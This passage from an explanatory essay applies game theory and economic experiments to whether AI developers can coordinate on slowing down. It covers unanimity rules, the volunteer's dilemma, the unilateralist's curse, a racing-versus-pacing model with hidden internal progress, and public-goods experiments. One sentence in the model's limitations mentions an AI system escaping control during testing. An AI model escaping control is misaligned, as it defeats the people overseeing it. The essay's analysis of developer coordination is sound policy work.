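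The states that stopped nuclear testing did not wait for all 44 ratifications. From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only country to carry out a nuclear test, while the major nuclear powers kept to moratoria they had declared themselves. The treaty may well have helped, though, since most states had promised to respect it.

The Conference on Disarmament had produced no further treaty by 2025. In 2009 its members adopted a program of work that included negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons), but Pakistan blocked the next steps, objecting that a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock. More talking was unlikely to resolve this conflict of interest. A side payment or a broader treaty might have resolved it, but the consensus rule allowed Pakistan to block negotiations on either.

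### Voting when only a unanimous yes counts

A group that requires unanimity can also make mistakes even when all its members want the same thing. Juries are the standard example. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked how a rational juror would vote if conviction required every vote. The juror's own vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others probably have strong evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence points to innocence may vote to convict anyway.

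The same reasoning applies to a group that must decide unanimously whether to hold back. Suppose there are six members, there is a 50% chance that restraint is necessary, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each member has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and one member's evidence suggests that restraint is unnecessary. If the other five vote for restraint based on their own evidence, the odds that it is necessary are (0.7/0.3)⁵ × (0.3/0.7), or about 30 to 1, so that member should vote for restraint too.

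If everyone reasons like this, however, a yes vote is no longer good evidence. In equilibrium, a member with evidence against restraint votes for it with some probability s, and must do equally well by voting either way. For these numbers, the condition is

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)⁵ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)⁵,

which gives an s of about 65%. The table compares the results with those of a rule that requires only four votes out of six.

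| Rule and way of voting | Group holds back when it should | Group holds back when it need not |
|---|---|---|
| All six must agree; each follows its own evidence | 12% | 0.1% |
| All six must agree; members vote strategically | 52% | 19% |
| Four of six must agree; each follows its own evidence | 74% | 7% |

Strategic voting makes the unanimity rule much less likely to block restraint that the group needs, but it also causes more false alarms, in which the group holds back unnecessarily. Both errors are less common under the four-vote rule. Larger groups don't solve the problem, since a group of three would hold back unnecessarily 14% of the time and a group of six 19% of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

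Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six people. They varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

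*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Members who can talk first may pool their evidence, so they have less need to guess it from a vote. After a failed vote, a group can usually try again, which makes a mistaken refusal less final. But jurors are supposed to share an aim, and AI developers may not. A developer that would gain from a rival's delay has a reason to exaggerate the evidence of danger, and one that wants to keep going has a reason to understate it.

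### Waiting without an approval rule

Groups can fail to act even when any member is free to do so. Suppose one developer's work would be enough to protect all of them, such as building and publishing a reliable test for a dangerous capability. Every developer wants the test, but each would prefer that another developer pay for it. Diekmann (1985) analyzed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

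Let U be the value of the test to each of N developers, and K, which is smaller than U, the cost of producing it. A developer that volunteers gets U − K for certain. One that waits gets U if at least one of the others volunteers and nothing otherwise. If every developer volunteers with the same probability p, volunteering and waiting are equally good when (1 − p)^(N−1) = K/U. Therefore

p = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N−1)),

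and the probability that nobody volunteers is (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the test is worth 4 to each developer and costs 1. With two developers, each volunteers 75% of the time, and nobody volunteers about 6% of the time. With five, each volunteers only 29% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 18%. With ten, the figures are 14% and 21%. Adding developers makes it less likely that anyone volunteers. Developers don't gain by waiting, either, since each gets 3 on average, the same as it would get by always volunteering.

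The outcome improves when failure does more damage. If the test is worth 8 to each of the five developers, the chance that nobody volunteers is only 7%. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* makes the same observation and reaches the counterintuitive conclusion that a group can benefit from deliberately raising the damage from failure. Cost-sharing is a less drastic remedy. If the cost to each volunteer falls fast enough as others join, larger groups can do better than small ones.

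An announcement can solve the problem completely. The game also has equilibria in which one developer volunteers and the others rely on it, but the developers have to know which one will volunteer. They know this once one of them publicly says it will do the work and the others believe it. This applies only to measures that one party can provide for all. One developer delaying its own training run usually doesn't qualify, because the delay doesn't remove the danger from the other runs.

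### The case against acting alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the best-known argument for asking others first. It describes an act that any member of a group can take and that affects everyone. All the members want only what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the act is good or bad contain random errors. If each member acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

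Suppose the true value of the act is V, and each party's estimate is V plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance one. If V is −1, the act is harmful, and a party mistakenly thinks it beneficial when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five independent parties makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. None of them is reckless or biased, and their average estimate is probably right.

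When everyone must approve, the problem is exactly reversed. If the act is worth +1, each party has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful, and the chance that at least one of the five blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr remained in the underworld.

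| Rule for five parties | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote therefore guards well against both errors when the parties share an aim and their mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": a party that could act or veto alone should do so less readily, by enough to remove the group's bias. Sharing evidence may achieve this. If it doesn't, each party can ask what the act would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. In their example, where the act is as likely to be good as bad beforehand, a party in a group of four should act only if its estimate is above about 1, rather than zero.

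The same advice, with the signs reversed, applies to a party with a veto. One of four such parties should block a measure only if it estimates the measure's value at below about −1. Mild doubts are not enough, because a veto changes the outcome only when everyone else is in favor, and their agreement is evidence that the doubts are mistaken. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror reasons the same way.

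Who gets to vote is a harder question. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes five nations that could each carry out a project to change the climate. Four would accept the result of a majority vote, while the fifth would go ahead regardless. The draft makes a case for excluding the fifth, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own. The same argument applies to a developer that wants a say in whether others delay but would never delay itself, although excluding it from the vote would not stop it from racing.

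The 2013 draft also admits that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Conformity would have required Galileo to give in to the Church, and would probably have required Daniel Ellsberg to keep the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War secret. In reply, the draft suggests that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, or that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that an excess of unilateral action did some good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, gives this historical evidence much more weight and defends acting alone.

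### Restraint is different from release

The unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to releasing something dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues describe how an American magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew it and all had kept it secret. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model is in a similar position, because one release is enough to affect everyone and nobody can take it back. In such cases, wrongly acting does more harm than wrongly holding back, so it makes sense to require other people's approval.

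A developer that delays a training run usually leaves its rivals free to continue, and it can start the run later if the danger turns out to be small. If the delay was unnecessary, the developer loses some time and revenue, and the public gets a useful product later. Blocking a necessary delay is more often the serious error. This is a reason to let any developer hold back without the others' approval.

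Requiring everyone to approve restraint also lets any one party race alone. Suppose that a new kind of training run is worth −1 to the world and that five developers could each carry it out. If a joint pause requires all five to agree, the most optimistic developer decides whether the run takes place, and there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument against requiring unanimity for a pause. A developer that cites the curse as its reason for not pausing alone also has to justify being free to race alone.

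A serious objection is that the model assumes an act has the same value whoever takes it, but the value of restraint depends on who holds back and who keeps developing. If the more careful developer delays, a less careful one may finish first.

Whether restraint is dangerous depends on how much of its lead the careful developer loses. Suppose that developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 10% if the careful developer wins and 20% if its rival does, so the total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%. A long delay for safety work would halve the risk from the careful developer's system to 5%, but would lower its chance of finishing first to 40%. The total risk would then be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, which is still 14%, because the rival's better chance of winning would cancel out the benefit of the safety work.

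The same delay lowers the total risk from 12% to 11% if the rival's system carries a 15% risk, but raises it from 18% to 20% if the rival's system carries a 30% risk. If the safety work reduces the careful developer's chance of winning only from 60% to 55%, the work lowers the total risk unless the rival's system is more than 65% likely to cause a catastrophe. The objection therefore has little force against outside evaluators, better security or a short delay, but considerable force against a long pause by a developer with a narrow lead. The calculation assumes that taking the lead doesn't change how careful the rival is, which may not be true.

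Developers also cannot simply trust their own estimates of how careless the others are. If two rivals each hold back only when they think the other is at least as safe, and each thinks itself safer, neither will hold back, and at least one of them is wrong. This is another form of the unilateralist's curse, because the developer that most exaggerates its rivals' carelessness is the most likely to race. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues in Britain because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British atomic project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

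## How a rival responds when one developer slows down first

When one developer slows down first, the shared danger may shrink for a while, and the rival gets a chance to catch up and may learn something about what the first developer knows. The value of slowing down first depends on how these changes affect the rival's best response. Economists call two parties' actions strategic substitutes when one doing more gives the other a reason to do less, and strategic complements when it gives the other a reason to do more. Restraint is a substitute in the game of chicken and a complement in an assurance game.

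### When one party's restraint lets the others relax

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Each country in his model weighs the cost of cutting one more unit against the benefit to itself. That benefit shrinks as the total cut by all countries grows, so when one country cuts more, the others cut less.

Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, calculate this for an experiment with five countries. If each follows its own interest, the first country cuts 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. For each of the four, cutting one more unit brings a benefit of 282 (500 minus the total) and costs 282 (six times the country's own cut).

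Suppose the first country now cuts 40. If the other four each stayed at 47, the total would be 228, and one more unit would be worth only 272 to each of them, less than it costs. So they each cut 46 instead, where the benefit and cost of one more unit are both 276, and the total is 224. The leader's ten extra units raise the total by six. On the same formulas, the leader's payoff falls by about 1,030 while each of the other four gains about 1,950, so the five countries together come out ahead.

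The timing can reduce the total cut. If the first country cares only about its own payoff and must announce its cut before the others choose, it knows that they will make up part of whatever it leaves undone, so it cuts about 18 units instead of 30. The others raise their cuts to about 48 each, and the total falls from 218 to 211.

Hoel also looked at what happens if the countries negotiate afterwards. According to Sturm and Weimann's summary, the leader's early cuts weaken its bargaining position, and the eventual agreement reduces emissions by less than it would have if no country had moved first. The same could happen between AI developers. A company that has already admitted outside evaluators, and will keep them whatever its rivals do, cannot offer to admit them in exchange for a concession.

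The rest of the argument applies better to published safety research, where developers already face the volunteer's dilemma, than to a training delay. A cut in emissions by any country helps because emissions add up. But if the danger comes from the most advanced model in the world, a delay by a developer in third place does not reduce that danger and gives the leader no reason to relax.

Even for emissions, the result depends on how the parties interact. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, add international trade and split a country's response to cuts elsewhere into free riding, a shift of polluting production, and a change in income. With trade, cuts by one group of countries can lead others to cut too, purely out of self-interest.

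### When restraint is evidence

Hoel deliberately did not consider whether a good example might lead others to do the same. One reason it might is that the leader knows something the others don't. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader without authority could get rational people to follow her when she has an incentive to mislead them. His answer was that she can lead by example. If the better-informed leader works hard first, the others can infer that the effort is worthwhile, because she would not have made it otherwise.

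Suppose a developer's private tests show whether the next generation of models is dangerous, and its rival would slow down if it believed there was a danger. The developer would gain 4 units from the rival's slowdown in either case, and would avoid a further loss of 6 if the danger is real. It would then benefit from issuing a warning even if its tests found nothing, so the rival should ignore a warning alone. Now suppose the developer can back its warning with a delay of its own, losing 1 unit per month. A developer that was bluffing would gain only if the delay were shorter than four months, while one that had found a danger would accept up to ten. A six-month delay would therefore be good evidence that the danger is real, but a one-month delay would not.

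A safety measure that requires little sacrifice is a poor signal of danger, even if it is worth taking for other reasons. The rival must also be able to see the sacrifice. If it suspects that the developer was short of computing power and would have had to wait anyway, it will learn nothing about the danger from the delay.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) applies this idea to Hoel's problem. In the original model, each country wants the others to think that cutting emissions is expensive for it, so that they expect it to do little and do more themselves. Brandt instead assumes that costs are the same everywhere and that one country can pay to find out what they are. If it discovers that cuts are cheap, it can prove this only by making large ones, and the others then cut more because they have learned that cuts are cheap for them too. The more closely the countries' costs are correlated,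 the more likely a country is to benefit from going first.

If an AI developer delays a model because of a fault in its own security, a rival learns little about the models it is building itself. The rival learns something it can use if the delay results from a discovery about how all such models behave, or shows that customers will put up with waiting.

Countries considering whether to act first differ in how strongly they expect others to respond. The most optimistic country is the most likely to act, so it is also likely to have overestimated the response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overvalued the prize, and suggests that it may explain why countries take such initiatives although others seldom reward them. For the same reason, the developer most confident that its rivals will follow should lower its confidence.

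People follow a leader for reasons besides evidence. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) point out in *Leadership and Economic Theory* that Hermalin's model leaves out inspiration, and they try to add it. Experiments are needed to find out how real people respond to a leader.

### A race against a moving threshold

Neither account includes a race. A country that cuts emissions doesn't lose a lead by doing so, and Hermalin's followers are not trying to overtake their leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 working paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that compete for profit and share a risk of disaster:

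- At every moment each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its development so far.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing along the threshold means developing at exactly this speed.
- Only the more advanced firm's capability matters for the risk. At or below the threshold there is none. Above it, disaster strikes with some probability per unit of time, called the hazard, which stays constant or rises with the distance from the threshold.
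- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

A pause above the threshold doesn't end the risk at once. The existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

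Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its conduct depends on its position:

- If it is behind, it races to catch up.
- If it is ahead, it chooses the most profitable moment to let the other catch up, which may be immediately, later or never.
- If the two are tied below the threshold, it races until it reaches the threshold.
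- If they are tied on the threshold, it paces.
- If they are tied a little above the threshold, it pauses until safety arrives and then paces.
- If they are tied far above the threshold, it races.

Even under the pacing strategy, the follower races while it is behind, because its progress does not move the frontier and so adds nothing to the risk. This resembles Hoel's result, since one firm's restraint lets the other go faster. The resemblance ends once the two are level, because whichever firm then goes faster will push the frontier above the threshold and put both firms' profits at risk.

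### Three levels of risk

Because the hazard may rise during a race, the paper reduces it to one number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth the same to the firms. If they start level on the threshold, and we measure value in multiples of the rate at which each is earning at the start, then

- joint pacing is worth 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
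- joint racing is worth 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

In the paper's worked example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.9. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9 ≈ 0.3448. The main theorem divides all cases into three by the size of λ. In its equilibria, each firm's choice depends only on the current position and is a best reply from every position the firms could reach.

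| Effective hazard | With the example's numbers | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; no equilibrium has the firms pace forever from a tie on the threshold |
| (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| λ > (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

Below the first cutoff, both firms prefer the joint race. Racing instead of pacing raises the growth rate of each firm's profit by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here, and this gain outweighs the risk. No agreement to pace could hold, because either firm can do at least as well by racing alone. If it races from a tie, its rival cannot overtake it, so its risk is the same as in a joint race and its profit is at least as high.

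The second cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. For each unit of capability that both firms give up, each loses α from its own restraint but gains back β from its rival's. If the rival will race regardless, the firm loses the full α, so the risk must be greater before slowing down is worthwhile.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. With λ at 0.9, both prefer pacing to racing, but each would race if it were sure the other would always race. The static models of the catastrophe threshold have the same structure, but here each firm can observe the other and respond, so we can trace the effects of a first move.

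### One slowdown, two outcomes

Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The leader slows to the speed of safety, which is half the rival's speed, so the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The rival's strategy makes no difference up to this point.

If the rival also slows down, the firms stay on the threshold together and there is never a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the slowdown is then worth 0.370 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If the rival keeps racing, the leader does best to start racing again, having lost its lead in exchange for a short period of safety. Slowing down and then racing again is worth 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start, so a leader that expects this response will not slow down.

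The leader cannot tell these rivals apart by watching them catch up, because both race until they are level. It has to decide based on what it expects the rival to do next. With the example's numbers, slowing down has a better expected outcome than racing forever if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to pace once they are level. This threshold is fairly low because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival has not slowed down.

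The threshold rises quickly as the lead grows. The table shows the same calculation for other leads, and racing from the start is worth about 0.345 in every row.

| Leader's initial lead | Slowing first, if the rival then paces | Slowing first, if the rival keeps racing | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
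| 0.30 | 0.344 | 0.335 | None is enough |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down eventually gives up its whole lead, so the larger the lead, the less it gains from the safety that follows. Roussel and colleagues found that a large lead could instead make a frontrunner willing to pause alone, because their states compete for a single prize that a frontrunner with a big enough lead will probably win even after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits all along, and those profits depend on staying ahead. Their model describes a real developer better if the developer cares more about today's market than about who builds superintelligence first.

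When the effective hazard is above the second cutoff, and only then, the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival will never follow. At an effective hazard of 1.2, with the same lead of 0.10, slowing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.322 to the leader, compared with 0.3125 for racing throughout. This supports only a temporary slowdown, and the leader must choose again once the rival catches up.

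### Starting too late

The pacing strategy leads to pacing only from some starting points. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth while the risk remained. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 at any distance above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged, two tied firms will stop only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. Racing would take them that far in about 0.12 units of time, little more than half the time the rival needed to catch up in the example. An agreement that both firms would have welcomed at the threshold can therefore soon become unattractive to both, even though neither has changed its view of the danger.

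Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out the racing equilibrium, because keeping pace with safety would hardly slow firms down. A higher hazard and more patience also favor pacing. However, if the risk grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop.

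### What a firm that pauses can count on

So far each firm has responded only to the current position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers strategies that depend on the firms' full history. For example, the firms could agree to pace until either one stops, and then to race forever. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is a best reply to racing, so the threat to race is believable. The firms can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to a joint race, now and at every later point. This result holds for many kinds of profit function.

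A further argument shows that a firm that pauses may have some protection without any such agreement. Its rival also loses everything in a disaster, and this limits how recklessly a profit-seeking rival will behave. The argument goes as follows:

1. From a tie on the threshold, either firm can secure the value of a joint race by racing. No equilibrium can give it less.
2. Suppose one firm pauses for a short time and the rival races ahead. The rival can then wait for safety to catch up, pace for a while, and later collect at least the value of a joint race. Whatever it does in equilibrium must be worth at least as much to it as this safer course.
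3. To earn that much, the rival has to be reasonably likely to survive. Since a disaster hits both firms or neither, the paused firm is just as likely to survive, which guarantees it a certain minimum value. This may exceed the value of a joint race.
4. Each firm can expect at least this minimum at any later tie on the threshold. Putting the new minimum into step 2 in place of the value of a joint race may raise it again, and so on until it stops rising.

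If the final minimum payoff is higher than the value of a joint race, it cannot be an equilibrium for firms tied at the threshold to race forever. The minimum also puts an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, because firms that ran a greater risk would earn less than the minimum.

A pause gives a firm only limited protection. The firm is sure to survive if its rival does, but its profits shrink as the rival pulls ahead. With the example's values of α, β and r, and equal current profits, the guarantee in step 3 is only a quarter of what the rival can expect. The full argument also requires r to exceed α and safety to advance at more than half of full speed. The example just misses the second condition. At low levels of risk, the minimum that a pause guarantees is no better than the value of racing.

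An outcome that suits both firms is not always the safest for everyone else. In some cases where a firm's own progress brings it large returns, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster.

### Hidden progress

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In practice, developers use models internally before they release them. The paper therefore adds a deployment lag, L, between developing a model and releasing it. Until then, the model earns nothing, poses no risk and is invisible to the rival.

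A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race unnoticed for a lag of L units of time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close if both keep racing. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more rewarding. If λ is below the first cutoff, pacing is impossible at any lag. If λ is between the cutoffs and the hazard never rises to (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing only up to a certain lag. If λ is at or above the second cutoff, a secret lead is not worth the risk of using it, so the firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

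The next table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2 as before.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Secret lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None is short enough | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | – |

Transparency matters most when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Cooperation breaks down at a hazard of 0.6 if the lag is one-sixth of the longest that firms can tolerate at a hazard of 0.9.

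Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way they suggest is to embed evaluators, such as staff from METR, an organization that tests AI models. This gives Amodei's first step a strategic purpose beyond catching dangerous behavior. If one firm admits evaluators who report what they see, its rival would notice at once if the firm secretly sped up, so the firm has less to gain from doing so. But the rival's temptation to cheat depends on how quickly others can see the rival's progress, which the first firm's openness doesn't change. One company can therefore make its own promise to pace more believable, but pacing still requires both companies' progress to be visible.

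Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could become more reckless when they knew more about each other's progress. The two results differ because each team in that earlier model chooses its precautions once, so a team that learns it is just behind can respond only by taking fewer. Here the firms can adjust their speed at any time, and when they see a rival's progress, they also see that it has kept to the agreement.

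### What the model leaves out

The theorem assumes two firms with the same profit function and the same view of the risk. If a third firm always raced, slowing down would fail for the leader, as in the unsuccessful version of the example, whatever the second firm did.

In the model, safety progresses at a fixed speed, so a developer can't speed it up during a pause. A company that moves its engineers from training to safety work hopes to do just that, so the model may understate the value of slowing down. It also omits the direct cost of development, although a real developer that delays a training run can put off paying for it.

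Other simplifications make pacing look easier than it is. The lag model assumes that firms know where the threshold lies, how fast it is moving and how the risk grows beyond it. In the climate experiments, groups stopped cooperating when they were unsure of the threshold. The model also treats unreleased AI systems as harmless, so it leaves out any danger from a system that escapes control during testing.

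The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, which makes pacing harder to support. Suppose that racing makes a firm's own profit grow at 40% a year, that its rival's racing takes off 20%, and that a firm choosing safety moves at half of full speed. Pacing would then become possible only once the effective hazard reached 10% a year, and racing would stop being an equilibrium only above 20%. Both thresholds rise with the growth rate of the business, so in a booming market two such firms could keep racing despite dangers that almost anyone else would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of the wider losses into account.

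## Experiments on leaders, followers and races

If we know the parties' payoffs, we can work out how each should respond to another's restraint. People may respond differently because they care about fairness, misunderstand the game or copy whoever moves first. Economists study how people respond by running experiments in which volunteers' pay depends on their own and other players' choices.

### Giving when others give

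In a public goods game, each member of a group divides some money between a private account and a project that benefits everyone. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave 20 tokens to each member of a group of four. Each token put into the project paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the giver got back only 0.4. Each member ended up with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave. But a player who cares only about money gives nothing, whatever the others do, which makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma.

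The researchers wanted to know how much each person would give if they knew what the others were giving. Each person chose a fixed contribution and also filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then picked one person in each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their fixed amounts, so any table entry could cost real money. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain from a good reputation.

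Of the 44 students in Zurich who took part, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Another six roughly matched the others up to ten tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fit none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators tended to give less than the others did. Only four students always matched the others exactly, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.

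This may explain why contributions fall over time in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Suppose two people who match the others' average play with two free riders, and the matchers begin by giving 12 tokens each. Each matcher sees the other three give an average of 4, so both give 4 in the next round and about 1 in the round after. With three matchers and one free rider, the matchers' contributions still fall from 12 to 8 and then to about 5. If companies promised to match their rivals' average restraint, that restraint could shrink in the same way, even if most of them were willing to hold back.

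Later studies broadly confirm the pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications, which had more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a positive amount regardless of what others did, which is the laboratory equivalent of a unilateral commitment. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Switzerland, although the mix of other types differed. Eichenseer and Moser (2023), in *Conditional cooperation*, found that people are also fairly consistent from one game to another. In their study, a prisoner's dilemma identified conditional cooperators well but selfish players less reliably.

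It is less clear why people behave this way. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, so that nobody else could benefit from their generosity, and about half still looked like conditional cooperators. Wang and colleagues (2024) replied that, with better instructions, no more than 4% of players misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the players in one of Wang's two studies answered another basic question wrongly. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a given round depends on what the others give. (It doesn't.)

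If confusion is common, contributions may fall because players learn which choices earn them more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated information about other people's choices from information about a player's own earnings, and concluded that learning to earn more matters more than disappointment with free riders. A company with staff to study its incentives is less likely to be confused, so the estimate that half of companies would cooperate conditionally may be too high.

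Contests, in which players spend money to win a prize, are closer to a race. *Identifying types in contest experiments* (Fallucchi, Mercatanti and Niederreiter, 2021) found that most players responded in kind to their rivals' previous choices when they faced the same people every round. Groups with more such players wasted less. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, significantly fewer players did so. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the same few developers face each other year after year.

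### What a leader gains by going first

A visible first contribution can raise the group's total earnings but leave the leader worse off. In the Zurich game, giving one more token costs the leader 0.6 tokens after the return from the project. The leader recovers this only if the three followers together give at least 1.5 more tokens in response. If half of people match the leader exactly and the rest give nothing, three followers add 1.5 tokens on average, so the leader just breaks even. Someone who leads by example among people like the Zurich students should therefore not expect to gain much. Followers who give less than the leader also end up with more money than the leader, by the difference between their contributions.

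Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) tested this kind of leadership in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. One member of each group gave first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once, and contributions rose further when the leader could also exclude members. It made little difference whether one person always led or the members took turns. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders earned considerably more.

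The leaders in those experiments had no information that their followers lacked. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) compared leaders with and without private information. Participants played in pairs, and for each contribution both players received 0, 0.75 or 1.5 times its cost, with equal probability.

Suppose only one of the two players knows the return. If they choose at the same time, the uninformed player expects an average return of 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, and gives nothing. If the informed player goes first and gives, the follower can infer that the return is probably not zero. The other possible returns average 1.125, so the follower gains by giving too. The leader then gains by giving when the return is 0.75, since two contributions bring the leader 1.5.

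The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Going first raised contributions when only the leader knew the return, but not when both players knew it. This finding supports Hermalin's theory that leading by example works by revealing what the leader knows. The finding is less encouraging for a developer that hopes to lead by good conduct alone, although Güth and colleagues' results suggest that an example can sometimes work without private information.

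### When the least careful player decides

If any one of several advanced models could cause a catastrophe, the risk depends largely on the most careless developer. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied a game in which everyone's earnings similarly depended on whoever did least. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7, but only 70 cents if all chose 1.

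Nobody could gain by free riding, because a player who did less than the others also lowered their own earnings. This is an assurance game with several players, in which the only reason to choose a low effort is fear that someone else will. But groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest effort, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the highest.

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate because each player has to rely on more people. Someone choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. If players decide independently, each of the others must be at least 50% likely to choose 7 in a group of two, 84% in a group of five and 95% in a group of 15. Five developers would therefore need considerably more trust in one another than two would, even if all of them preferred joint restraint.

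### An AI race with real players

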